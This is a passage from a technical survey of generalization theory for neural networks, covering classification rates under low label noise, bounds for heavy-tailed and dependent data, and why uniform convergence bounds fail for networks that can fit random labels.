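Farrell and colleagues need the rate to estimate the average effect of a treatment. Their method estimates two unknown functions with networks and combines them, and the usual confidence interval is valid if each squared error falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$. For fully connected networks this requires $\beta>d$, so with 20 input variables $f^*$ must have at least 21 bounded derivatives.

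In simulations with 10,000 examples and 20 or 100 variables, the method's 95% intervals contained the true effect between 90% and 96% of the time across nine architectures. The simulated functions were linear or quadratic, and therefore infinitely differentiable. The results support the method for smooth targets but don't test the condition $\beta>d$.

### Classification with little label noise

In classification, the variance of the excess loss depends on how noisy the labels are. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ has label $+1$. The best classifier predicts $+1$ when $\eta(x)>\frac12$, and a classifier that disagrees with it at $x$ has an expected error there that is higher by $|2\eta(x)-1|$. Where $\eta(x)$ is close to $\frac12$, a classifier can often disagree with the best one while their error rates hardly differ. The variance of the excess loss is then much larger than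 its mean, and localisation fails.

Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced a condition in 1999 that limits how often this happens. For some $q\ge0$ and all small $t>0$,

$$\mathbb P\big(|2\eta(x)-1|\le t\big)\le\alpha\,t^q .$$

Suppose that a classifier disagrees with the best one on a share $D$ of inputs. At most $\alpha t^q$ of these have $|2\eta(x)-1|\le t$, so the excess error is at least $t(D-\alpha t^q)$. Choosing $t$ so that $\alpha t^q=D/2$ shows that $D$ is at most a constant times $e^{q/(q+1)}$, where $e$ is the excess error. The variance of the excess loss is at most $D$. For a class with $p$ parameters, the fixed point becomes

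$$\rho=\sqrt{\rho^{\,q/(q+1)}\,\frac pn},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\rho=\Big(\frac pn\Big)^{\frac{q+1}{q+2}} .$$

The exponent is $\frac12$ for $q=0$, where the condition imposes nothing, and it tends to 1 as $q$ grows.

Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, combine this with approximation by ReLU networks. They assume that $\eta$ is a composition of simple functions, each of which either takes the maximum of some variables or is $\beta$-smooth in at most $d_*$ variables. For $\beta\ge1$, their networks reach an expected excess error of order

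$$\Big(\frac{\log^3n}n\Big)^{\frac{(q+1)\beta}{d_*+(q+2)\beta}},$$

and they prove that no method can do better, apart from the logarithm. If $\eta$ has no compositional structure, then $d_*=d$ and the formula agrees with a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues. The table takes $\beta=2$ and $d_*=4$.

| Noise exponent $q$ | Exponent of the rate | Factor on $n$ that halves the excess error |
|---|---|---|
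| 0 | 1/4 | 16 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 3.4 |
| $\infty$ | 1 | 2 |

The compositional assumption matters more than the noise. If $\eta$ were a general function of all 784 pixels, with $\beta=2$ and $q=1$, halving the excess error would take about $10^{59}$ times as many images. Both calculations leave out the logarithm.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why analyses that use only the range of the loss give slow rates. These analyses integrate a tail of the form $e^{-nt^2}$ over all $t$, and the integral is of order $1/\sqrt n$ even for a class with one member. An earlier bound for convolutional networks used Hoeffding's inequality in this way and gave an excess error no better than $n^{-1/8}$. In the setting of the table, the optimal rate is $n^{-1/4}$ even when $q=0$.

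The networks of Zhang and colleagues minimise the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf(x))$. The excess hinge loss is never smaller than the excess error, so a rate for the hinge loss also holds for the error. For the logistic loss, the general comparison involves a square root, which halves the exponent of the rate. The logistic loss also has an unbounded target wherever the label is certain. Zhang and colleagues handle this by measuring the variance against a substitute for the best predictor. In their earlier work with the logistic loss, the resulting constant is $12{,}500\log^2(1+e^F)$ for outputs limited to $[-F,F]$. With $F=\log n$ and 60,000 examples, this is about 1.5 million, which is too large for the fast rate to show at that sample size.

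Digit images probably satisfy the noise condition with a large $q$, since people rarely disagree about whether a digit is odd or even. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about image classification in general. But their theorem bounds the excess error averaged over samples and gives no tail probability. It also assumes an exact minimiser over networks with a limited number of non-zero weights, and the right limit depends on $\beta$, $d_*$ and $q$, which nobody knows in practice.

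Under the hard-margin condition (the case $q=\infty$), $|2\eta(x)-1|$ is at least some $h>0$ at every input, and the excess error can fall faster than $1/n$. If a network estimates $2\eta-1$ with an error below $h$ everywhere, the sign of its output is right at every input and its excess error is zero. The expected excess error is therefore at most the probability that the estimate is off by $h$ or more somewhere, and that probability can fall faster than any power of $n$.

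*Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers* (Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) proves such rates for networks trained with squared loss and a penalty on the weights. Under the hard-margin condition, the excess error is of order $n^{-a}$, where $a$ can be arbitrarily large if $\eta$ is smooth enough. The smoothness condition depends on the input distribution for ReLU networks, but ordinary derivatives suffice for tanh and sigmoid networks. Under the weaker condition with finite $q$, the exponent is at most about 1 and also depends on how flat the loss is around its minimisers. When another network of the same kind generates the labels, the excess error falls exponentially in $n$. These bounds hold once $n$ reaches some $n_0$ that depends on the parameters of the problem.

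## Regression with heavy-tailed noise or dependent data

The theorems so far assume that the loss has an upper limit and that the examples are independent. Regression often violates both. Insurance claims have no natural maximum, and today's temperature depends on yesterday's. Weaker uniform bounds still hold, and how much weaker depends on how quickly the tails of the noise fall and how quickly the dependence fades.

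### One large observation

McDiarmid's inequality requires a limit on how much one example can change the training loss, and squared loss has no such limit. If a network outputs 0 for one of 60,000 inputs, changing that input's target from 0 to 1,000 raises the training loss by $10^6/60{,}000$, or about 17, and a larger target raises it more.

A better proof cannot fully remove this problem. Suppose that $y=f_0(x)+\varepsilon$, where the noise satisfies $\mathbb P(|\varepsilon|>t)=t^{-6}$ for $t\ge1$. The squared loss of $f_0$ is then $\varepsilon^2$, which has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. For its average over 60,000 examples to exceed 1.5 by 0.05, it is enough that a single squared error exceeds about 3,000, which happens with probability about $60{,}000/3{,}000^3$, or two in a million. If the average were normally distributed with the same mean and variance, the probability of exceeding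 1.5 by 0.05 would be about $10^{-45}$. Doubling the sample size divides the two-in-a-million probability by only 4.

If the loss exceeds $w$ with probability of order $w^{-k}$ for some $k>2$, the average of $n$ losses exceeds its mean by a fixed $s$ with probability of order $n^{1-k}s^{-k}$. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026) call this the big-jump phenomenon in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*. A few finite moments therefore cannot guarantee an exponential tail for the plain average.

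Several authors have extended McDiarmid's inequality to functions that can change by an unbounded amount when one input changes, and the tails that Eshima and colleagues list for them follow the same pattern. If this change has a sub-exponential tail, one that falls at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$, the probability of a deviation $t$ is Gaussian for small $t$ and exponential for large $t$. If the change has only $k\ge2$ finite moments, the bound adds a polynomial term $t^{-k}$ to the Gaussian one. With $k$ between 1 and 2, only the polynomial term remains.

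### Population risk above empirical risk

A big jump makes the training loss too high, not too low. The deviation $Z_n^+$, the largest amount by which population risk exceeds empirical risk, can therefore have an exponential tail even when $Z_n$ does not. Let the losses be non-negative, and let $M_k$ be the largest $k$-th moment of any network's loss, for some $k$ with $1<k\le2$. Eshima and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class satisfies

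$$r(f)\le\hat r_n(f)+2R_n+M_k^{1/k}\Big(\frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n\Big)^{(k-1)/k}.$$

The proof allows large losses. Let $f$ be the network that maximises the gap computed without example $i$, so that $f$ does not depend on that example. Putting the example back lowers the maximum by at most $\ell(f(x_i),y_i)/n$, and the $k$-th moment of that drop is at most $M_k/n^k$. The proof then uses the inequality $e^{-u}\le1-u+u^k/k$, which holds for every $u\ge0$, so the loss needs no upper bound. McDiarmid's proof has to bound the expected value of $e^{tD}$ for changes $D$ of either sign, and a heavy upper tail makes that value infinite.

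For $k=2$ the last term is $\sqrt{2M_2\log(1/\delta)/n}$. If the losses lie in $[0,b]$, this is at most twice McDiarmid's term. In the example above, the loss of $f_0$ has second moment 3. If no network in the class has a larger second moment, the term is 0.021 for 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$. For $k=1.5$ the loss may have infinite variance, and the term shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$.

The result has two limitations. A finite $M_k$ does not make $R_n$ small or even finite, as Eshima and colleagues note. Bounding the excess risk of a trained network also requires bounding $\hat r_n(f^*)-r(f^*)$, the deviation that big jumps affect. For a loss with variance 0.75, Chebyshev's inequality bounds this deviation by 0.035 with a failure probability of 1%, but only by 3.5 with a failure probability of one in a million.

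### Adamczak's inequality

Losses whose tails fall like $e^{-t^\alpha}$ for some $\alpha>0$ are an intermediate case between bounded losses and losses with only a few finite moments. The $\psi_\alpha$ norm of a random variable $X$ measures the scale of such a tail. It is the smallest $\lambda$ for which $\mathbb E\exp((|X|/\lambda)^\alpha)\le2$, and this $\lambda$ satisfies $\mathbb P(|X|\ge t)\le2e^{-(t/\lambda)^\alpha}$. Tails with $\alpha=1$ are called sub-exponential, and smaller $\alpha$ allows heavier tails.

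Adamczak (2018), in *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes*, extends the variance-based inequalities of Talagrand and Bousquet to this setting. Subtract from each loss its expected value. Let $v$ be the largest variance of any network's loss, and let $Q$ be the $\psi_\alpha$ norm of the largest centred loss, in absolute value, that any network in the class has on any of the $n$ examples. For independent examples, $0<\alpha\le1$, $0<\eta<1$ and $\kappa>0$, with probability at least $1-4e^{-x}$,

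$$Z_n\le(1+\eta)\,\mathbb EZ_n+\sqrt{\frac{2(1+\kappa)\,v\,x}n}+\frac{C\,Q\,x^{1/\alpha}}n .$$

The constant $C$ depends only on $\alpha$, $\eta$ and $\kappa$. Adamczak states the result for sums. This version for averages follows the one in *Hyper-sparse optimal aggregation* (Gaïffas and Lecué, 2018).

The mean carries a factor $1+\eta$ because Bousquet's inequality has a cross term $2\sqrt{bx\,\mathbb EZ_n/n}$, where $b$ is the bound on the loss. This is at most $\eta\,\mathbb EZ_n+bx/(\eta n)$, which splits it between the mean and the last term. A smaller $\eta$ means a larger $C$. The middle term is the Gaussian part, and since $\kappa$ can be close to zero, it almost matches the central limit theorem for a single network. The last term accounts for large observations and is on the order of the largest loss in the sample, divided by $n$.

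In the proof, Adamczak splits each loss at a threshold of eight times the expected value of the largest loss in the sample. The part below the threshold is bounded, so the known inequality applies to it. By Markov's inequality, the part above the threshold is zero for the whole sample with probability at least $7/8$. A result of Jørgen Hoffmann-Jørgensen turns this into a bound on the expected supremum of the upper part, and a theorem of Talagrand shows that the tail of this supremum is no heavier than that of the largest single term.

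The largest of $n$ variables with bounded $\psi_\alpha$ norm has a norm of order $(\log n)^{1/\alpha}$, so $Q$ grows only logarithmically. The last term is therefore of order $(x\log n)^{1/\alpha}/n$, which for fixed $x$ is smaller than $1/\sqrt n$ once $n$ is large enough. If the mean is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so is the whole bound for such $n$. The required $n$ can be large, however. With 60,000 examples, 99% confidence and all other constants equal to 1, the Gaussian term is 0.014, while the last term is 0.0011 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.072 for $\alpha=\frac12$. For $\alpha=\frac12$, the last term falls below the Gaussian term only beyond about 6.5 million examples.

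For a gap of fixed size $s$, the probability of failure is of order $\exp(-c\,(ns)^\alpha/\log n)$ for some $c>0$, which is no longer exponentially small in $n$. With $\alpha=\frac12$, the exponent grows like $\sqrt n/\log n$.

The condition concerns the largest loss over the whole class, so the networks' outputs need some bound. If $|f|$ and $|f_0|$ are at most $M$, the squared loss is at most $(2M+|\varepsilon|)^2$. Gaussian noise then gives $\alpha=1$, and noise with tail $e^{-|t|}$ gives $\alpha=\frac12$. Log-normal noise has finite moments of every order but does not satisfy the condition for any $\alpha$.

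The mean needs separate treatment because the contraction lemma requires a limit on the slope of the loss, and the squared loss has none. On a given sample, though, the slope is at most twice the largest $|f(x_i)-y_i|$, which is of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ for sub-Gaussian noise (noise whose tail is no heavier than a normal variable's). Gaïffas and Lecué use this idea to combine predictors from a list of $M$. In the worst case, choosing a single predictor from the list has an excess risk of order $\sqrt{\log M/n}$. A weighted average of two well-chosen predictors has an excess risk of order $\log M/n$ if the targets are bounded and $\log M\log n/n$ if the noise is sub-Gaussian. With $M=1{,}000$ and $n=60{,}000$, these rates are 0.011, 0.00012 and 0.0013, ignoring constants. The sub-Gaussian rate is 11 times the bounded one, but still about an eighth of the rate for choosing a single predictor.

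### The Huber loss in deep regression

If the noise has only $q$ finite moments, no $\psi_\alpha$ norm need be finite. Fan, Gu and Zhou (2022), in *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?*, study this case for fully connected networks of width $m$ and depth $L$ whose outputs stay within a fixed limit. They assume that $\mathbb E[\varepsilon\,|\,x]=0$ and that $\mathbb E[|\varepsilon|^q\,|\,x]$ is bounded for some $q\ge2$. Instead of squared loss they use the loss that Peter Huber proposed in 1964,

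$$\ell_\tau(t)=\begin{cases}t^2/2 & |t|\le\tau\\ \tau|t|-\tau^2/2 & |t|>\tau,\end{cases}\qquad t=y-f(x).$$

The Huber loss is quadratic near zero and linear beyond $\tau$, so its slope never exceeds $\tau$ in magnitude. Outliers still affect the fit, but the bounded slope limits their influence. As $\tau$ tends to infinity, the Huber loss becomes the squared loss used in least squares.

Let $\omega=m^2L^2/n$, which is the order of the VC dimension divided by $n$ when one ignores logarithms. Fan and colleagues show that the squared error $\mathbb E(\hat f-f_0)^2$ is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

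$$\epsilon^2+\tau^{2-2q}+\min\big(\omega\tau,\ \omega^{1-1/q}\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the distance from $f_0$ to the nearest network in the class.

The term $\tau^{2-2q}$ bounds the squared bias caused by the cap, up to a constant. If the noise is asymmetric, cutting off its large values shifts its mean by at most $\mathbb E\big[|\varepsilon|\,\mathbf 1\{|\varepsilon|>\tau\}\big]$, which is at most a constant times $\tau^{1-q}$. The term $\omega\tau$ comes from localisation. The squared error $E$ satisfies $E\le\sqrt{\omega E}+\omega\tau$ up to constants, where the cap $\tau$ serves as the bound $b$ in Bousquet's inequality. Hence $E$ is at most of order $\omega(1+\tau)$.

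Without a cap, the limit comes from the noise. Networks in a class of this size can move their outputs towards the data at about $m^2L^2$ chosen points. The $m^2L^2$ largest of the $n$ noise values are of size about $\omega^{-1/q}$ when the tail is as heavy as the assumption allows. Moving the output by a fixed amount towards those points lowers the training loss by about $\omega\cdot\omega^{-1/q}$, which can offset a squared error of the same size. Fan and colleagues prove a lower bound by constructing networks that fit outliers in this way and have a lower training loss than $f_0$. Their upper bound is sharp up to logarithms in the worst case over smooth functions and noise distributions.

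The best cap balances $\tau^{2-2q}$ against $\omega\tau$, which gives $\tau=\omega^{-1/(2q-1)}$ and an error of $\omega^{1-1/(2q-1)}$. The Huber loss with $q$ moments therefore does as well as least squares with $2q-1$ moments. The table takes $\omega=0.01$, as with 60,000 examples and $m^2L^2=600$. The squared error falls as a power of $1/n$, and the last two columns give that power when the network grows at the best rate and $f_0$ has as many derivatives as inputs.

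| Finite moments $q$ | Error, least squares | Error, Huber | Exponent, least squares | Exponent, Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.046 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.025 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 4/7 | 8/13 |
| $\infty$ | 0.010 | 0.010 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With light-tailed noise the exponent is $2\beta/(2\beta+d)$ for $\beta$ derivatives and $d$ inputs, which is Stone's optimal value. Fan and colleagues reach it with fully connected networks because their approximation theorem is better than that of Farrell and colleagues. If the noise is symmetric, the cap causes no bias, and a fixed $\tau$ achieves the optimal exponent even for heavy-tailed noise. In practice $\tau$ is hard to choose, because its best value depends on $q$ and on the smoothness of $f_0$, which we don't know. The example network with 88,701 parameters has $\omega=1.5$, so none of these rates is useful for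 it at 60,000 examples.

The Huber loss also affects the probability of large errors. Fan and colleagues prove that the error bound fails with exponentially small probability when $\tau$ is at most of order $\omega^{-1/q}$, which is 10 for $q=2$ and $\omega=0.01$. For larger $\tau$, including least squares ($\tau=\infty$), the probability of an error $D$ times larger than the bound falls only as a power of $D$.

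### Phase transitions

*New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (Ding, Li and Xue, 2024) removes the restriction on $\tau$. With probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$, the squared error is at most the bound of Fan and colleagues plus $x\tau/n$, up to constants and logarithms. For 99% confidence, 60,000 examples and $\tau=100$, the extra term is 0.009, much smaller than the 0.1 that the table gives for least squares with two moments. The bound holds for every large $\tau$, but it worsens as $\tau$ grows and becomes useless as $\tau$ tends to infinity. This is unavoidable because least squares has no exponential tail. The paper's standard of robustness comes from Olivier Catoni, who in 2012 constructed a mean estimator whose error has a Gaussian tail for any distribution with finite variance.

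The improvement comes from bounding the expected supremum first, without assuming a bounded class. Let $F$ be the largest absolute value of any function in the class at a given example, and let $H$ be the logarithm of the covering number at the scale of the functions' standard deviation. Besides an entropy integral like Dudley's, the bound of Ding and colleagues contains the term

$$\inf_{u>0}\Big(\frac{uH}n+\mathbb E\big[F\,\mathbf 1\{F>u\}\big]\Big).$$

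Values of $F$ below the threshold $u$ behave like a bounded class, and values above it contribute only their mean. If $F$ has $q$ moments, that mean is at most of order $u^{1-q}$. The best threshold is then about $(n/H)^{1/q}$, and the sum of the two parts is of order $(H/n)^{1-1/q}$. With $H=600$, $n=60{,}000$ and $q=2$, these formulas give 10 and 0.1, and the second value agrees with the least-squares entry in the table. The same tools cover noise with infinite variance, and they give exponential tails for deep quantile regression with no moment assumptions.

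For least squares over larger classes, Ding and colleagues find that either the noise or the complexity of the class determines the rate. Suppose that the logarithm of the covering number grows like $\epsilon^{-a}$ as the scale $\epsilon$ shrinks. With light noise, the squared error falls like $n^{-2/(2+a)}$ for $a\le2$ and like $n^{-1/a}$ for $a>2$. If functions in the class can have tall, narrow spikes, noise with only $q$ finite moments adds a term of order $n^{-(1-1/q)}$. For $a=1$, this term slows the rate only if the noise has fewer than three moments. For $a=4$, the threshold is $4/3$ moments, so noise with 1.5 moments doesn't slow the rate even though its variance is infinite. If a small mean square forces a function in the class to be small everywhere, finite variance is enough to keep the light-noise rate for every $a\le2$. Deep ReLU networks can produce spikes, and the logarithm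 of their covering number grows only logarithmically in $1/\epsilon$, so noise that lacks any finite moment slows their rate.

### Blocking and coupling

Adamczak proved the inequality for unbounded losses partly to apply it to Markov chains. Under suitable conditions, one can cut such a chain at random times into independent blocks. A block can be arbitrarily long, so the sum of a bounded function over it is unbounded. The theory of unbounded losses therefore also applies to such dependent data.

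A more general method works for any series whose dependence fades over time, as measured by mixing coefficients. The coefficient $\beta(l)$ is the largest change that knowing the past can make to the probability of any event at least $l$ steps in the future, averaged over possible pasts. It is 0 for independent data, and a series is $\beta$-mixing if $\beta(l)$ tends to 0 as $l$ grows.

*Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh, 2026) takes every $g$-th observation to split a series of length $n$ into $g$ interleaved subsequences of about $n_*=n/g$ observations each. Neighbours within a subsequence are $g$ steps apart and nearly independent. A coupling lemma replaces them with exactly independent variables that have the same distributions, and a power of $\beta(g)$ controls the average distance between the original and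 replacement variables. The theorem for independent data then applies to each subsequence with effective sample size $n_*$, and a union bound over the subsequences multiplies the failure probability by $g$. A larger $g$ reduces the coupling error but leaves fewer observations in each subsequence.

For the independent part they use generic chaining, Talagrand's refinement of Dudley's argument. Dudley's lists of representatives have the same resolution everywhere in the class. Generic chaining limits the length of the list at step $k$ to $2^{2^k}$ and spends those entries where the class is most crowded. The resulting measure of complexity, $\gamma_\alpha$, is at most a constant times $\int(\log N(\epsilon))^{1/\alpha}d\epsilon$. If the differences between losses have $\psi_\alpha$ norms in proportion to the distances between networks, then $Z_n$ is at most of order

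$$(1+\gamma_2)\sqrt{\frac x{n_*}}+(1+\gamma_\alpha)\frac{x^{1/\alpha}}{n_*^{\min(1,1/\alpha)}}+\text{the coupling error},$$

with a failure probability of $5ge^{-x}$ plus a term for the coupling. Amorino and colleagues print the larger of 1 and $1/\alpha$ as the exponent of $n_*$, but their own bound for sums gives the smaller. The two agree at $\alpha=1$, the only case that their application to squared loss needs.

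That application assumes sub-Gaussian data and $\beta(l)\le l^{-\zeta}$ for some $\zeta>4$, and sets the effective sample size to $n_*=n^{(\zeta-4)/(\zeta+2)}$. With this choice, 60,000 observations count as 245 independent ones for $\zeta=10$, 3,800 for $\zeta=22$ and 31,400 for $\zeta=100$.

If mixing is exponential, a spacing of a constant times $\log n$ suffices, but the method still underestimates the effective sample size. In a series where each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus independent Gaussian noise, 60,000 observations estimate the mean about as precisely as 3,200 independent ones. The method gives an effective sample size of only 575, because $\beta(l)$ shrinks like $0.9^l$ and takes about 104 steps to fall to $1/60{,}000$. The union bound treats the subsequences separately, so it gains nothing from averaging over them.

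For a network with one hidden layer, $d$ inputs and weights in a fixed bounded set, the excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d\log(n_*)/n_*}$ with probability at least $1-13/n_*$, as long as the square root is below 1. The number of hidden units is fixed and affects only the constant. With ten inputs and $\zeta=10$, the square root is 0.47 for 60,000 observations, compared with 0.043 if the observations were independent. The theorem requires an activation that is zero at zero, so it covers the ReLU but not the sigmoid.

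Deep networks can do better than this when mixing is exponential. *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data* (Brown, 2026) extends the localisation argument of Farrell and colleagues to $\beta$-mixing series with sub-Gaussian data and no limit on the weights. The squared error falls at Stone's rate, up to logarithmic factors. The result covers mean, logistic and quantile regression, and it allows the distribution to change over time, which matters when forecasting a series that has not yet settled into its long-run behaviour.

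### Dependence without mixing

Some simple processes are not $\beta$-mixing. Let $x_t=(x_{t-1}+\xi_t)/2$, where each $\xi_t$ is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. The binary digits of $x_t$ are the tosses so far, so $x_t$ determines the whole past and $\beta(l)$ does not shrink as $l$ grows. Yet the effect of the past on the size of later values halves at every step.

Weak dependence captures this by asking only about smooth functions of the future. Kengne and Wade (2023), in *Penalized deep neural networks estimator with general loss functions under weak dependence*, use the largest amount $D$ by which knowledge of the past can shift the expected value of a function with slope at most 1 of any number of future observations. In the coin-toss process $D$ is at most 1. For bounded observations, a loss in $[0,b]$ and any $\nu$ between 0 and 1, one network satisfies

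$$\mathbb P\big(r(f)-\hat r_n(f)>s\big)\le\exp\Big(-n^\nu s+\tfrac12\,n^{2\nu-1}(b+D)^2\Big).$$

For a class of networks, Kengne and Wade multiply the right side by a covering number. Replacing a network with its representative in the cover uses half of $s$, so the exponent should contain $s/2$, but their theorem keeps $s$.

The exponent grows in magnitude like $n^\nu s$, while the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality grows like $ns^2$. With $\nu=\frac12$, $b=D=1$, $s=0.05$ and $n=60{,}000$, the exponent is $-10$, compared with $-300$ in Hoeffding's inequality for independent examples. Kengne and Wade derive a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ for the gap between empirical and expected risk.

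Much of the bound's looseness comes from fixing $\nu$ in advance. Since the inequality holds for every $\nu$, we can choose it so that $n^\nu=ns/(b+D)^2$, as long as this lies between 1 and $n$. The exponent becomes $-ns^2/(2(b+D)^2)$, which has Hoeffding's form and equals $-19$ in the example. For a class whose covering number has logarithm 500, the bound on the gap falls from a vacuous 4.1 to 0.52. Weak dependence of this kind therefore loosens the bound by a constant factor but does not slow its rate.

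The table lists the tails and rates. Rows 1–3, 6 and 7 concern the gap between risks for a fixed class, and rows 4 and 5 concern the squared error.

| Result | Assumption | Tail | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theorem | independent, loss in $[0,b]$ | $e^{-2ns^2/b^2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Adamczak | independent, largest loss has tail $e^{-t^\alpha}$ | Gaussian, then $e^{-(ns/(CQ))^\alpha}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
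| Eshima and colleagues, one side only | independent, loss with $k\le2$ moments | $e^{-c\,n\,s^{k/(k-1)}}$ | $n^{-(k-1)/k}$ |
| Fan and colleagues, least squares | independent, noise with $q$ moments | polynomial | $\omega^{1-1/q}$ |
| Fan and colleagues, Huber loss | independent, noise with $q$ moments | exponential | $\omega^{1-1/(2q-1)}$ |
| Amorino and colleagues | $\beta(l)\le l^{-\zeta}$, sub-Gaussian data | failure probability $13/n_*$ | $\sqrt{\log n_*/n_*}$ |
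| Kengne and Wade | weakly dependent, bounded | $e^{-n^\nu s}$ times a constant, $\nu\le\frac12$ | $n^{-1/4}$ as stated |

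## Trained networks that generalise where the uniform bound fails

A uniform bound is not useful for a class rich enough to fit any labels, even if the examples are independent and the loss is bounded. Many networks in everyday use belong to such classes and still have small test error. Restricting the class to the networks that training returns does not always help. In some problems, training almost always returns a good classifier, yet the uniform deviation over all the classifiers it can return is close to 1.

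### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained several standard networks with the same optimiser and settings as on the true labels, without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. With true labels, all four networks in the paper's table fit the training set perfectly.

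| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

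Guessing achieves a test accuracy of 10%. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor, and convolutional networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

The random-label experiment comes close to measuring the complexity in the basic theorem. If a class can produce every labelling of the sample, then $2\hat R_n=1$ and the bound is useless. Zhang and colleagues used images in ten categories, but they expect the same result with two. An imperfect search can only underestimate the complexity, so the successful fits give a valid lower bound on it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues in the other direction that if the class were simple, training and population risk would be close, so random labels, which force a high population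 risk, would also force a high training error.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any $n$ outputs on any $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates. All hidden units share one weight vector $a$, chosen so that the $n$ projections $\langle a,x_i\rangle$ differ. Unit $j$ switches on just below the $j$-th smallest projection. The output at the smallest projection then depends only on the first unit, the output at the next on the first two, and so on, so one can set the output weights in that order to match any targets. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels this takes 120,784 weights, more than the 88,701 parameters of the example network.

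Memorising in this way requires large weights. If the projections are evenly spaced over an interval of length 1 and the labels alternate between $-1$ and 1, the output has to change by 2 over every distance $1/n$. The output weights then have magnitude about $4n$, or 240,000 for 60,000 images. Random labels therefore rule out a useful bound for the class with unlimited weights, but not for networks with small weights.

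Normal amounts of weight decay did not keep the weights small enough to prevent memorisation. Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, and only AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, weight decay lowered the training accuracy on random labels from 95.2% to 87.8%.

### Bounds that grow with the sample

After 2016 many authors looked for bounds that depend on the weights found by training. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how two of these bounds change with the sample size $n$. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST with one example per gradient step, and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, while the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky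 and a related one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Quadrupling the number of training images cut the test error to 55% of its value and multiplied the bounds by about 2.6 or more.

The bounds have $\sqrt n$ in the denominator, but their numerators grow faster than $\sqrt n$. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$, and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. Measuring that distance from a better reference point would not help, because weights trained from the same initial values on two separate samples also ended further apart as $n$ grew. All the networks on the straight line between two such solutions had the same test error as the solutions.

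The bounds still grew as $n^{0.48}$ when Nagarajan and Kolter replaced the freely chosen margin of 10 with the median margin of the training set, which already makes the training loss one half. They also grew at widths 128 and 2,000.

With a larger batch size of 32, the bounds fell as $n^{-0.23}$ while the test error fell as $n^{-0.44}$. At those rates, halving the bound takes about twenty times as many images, and halving the test error takes about five times as many. At a fixed sample size of 16,384, the largest batches gave bounds roughly a hundredfold smaller than the smallest batches did, although the test error was slightly higher. So the bounds are also a poor guide to which batch size generalises better. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches leave more noise in the weights, which inflates the norms without harming the predictions.

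These measurements are consistent with the theorems, which hold for each norm limit separately. They show that training on more data leads to networks in larger classes, and that in this setting the classes grow too fast for the $\sqrt n$ to compensate. A better measure of size might still avoid the problem in some cases, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples in which no measure of size can work.

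### A linear classifier that memorises noise

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let each input have two parts. The signal part is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$ with a few coordinates. The noise part $z$ has $d$ independent normal coordinates with mean zero and variance $32/d$, so its squared length is close to 32. The noise is independent of the label. The classifier is linear, starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 that increases $yf(x)$ for every training example. Its weights are then

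$$w_{\text{signal}}=2nu,\qquad w_{\text{noise}}=\sum_{i=1}^n y_iz_i .$$

On any input, the signal adds $2nu\cdot2u=4$ to the margin. On a new input, the noise adds a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/d}$. The noise weights include $y_iz_i$ for each training example $i$, which adds another $\|z_i\|^2\approx32$ to that example's margin. With $d=400n$, or 24 million noise coordinates for 60,000 examples, the margin averages 36 on training examples and 4 on new ones, with a standard deviation of 1.6 for both, so the training error is zero and the true error is 0.6%.

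If we reverse the noise part of every training example but keep its signal and label, the memorised term changes sign and the margin becomes $4-32=-28$, again $\pm1.6$. The classifier therefore misclassifies every example in the flipped sample $S'$. Because normal noise is symmetric, $S'$ has exactly the same distribution as the training sample $S$, and is unusual only in its relation to this classifier.

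A uniform bound may ignore a set of samples with probability $\delta$. To get the tightest possible bound, choose the set $\mathcal S$ of samples to keep, with probability at least $1-\delta$, and let the class contain only the classifiers learned from samples in $\mathcal S$. The bound must then cover every pairing of a classifier in the class with a sample in $\mathcal S$. For a random $S$, four things hold at once:

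- $S$ belongs to $\mathcal S$, except with probability $\delta$.
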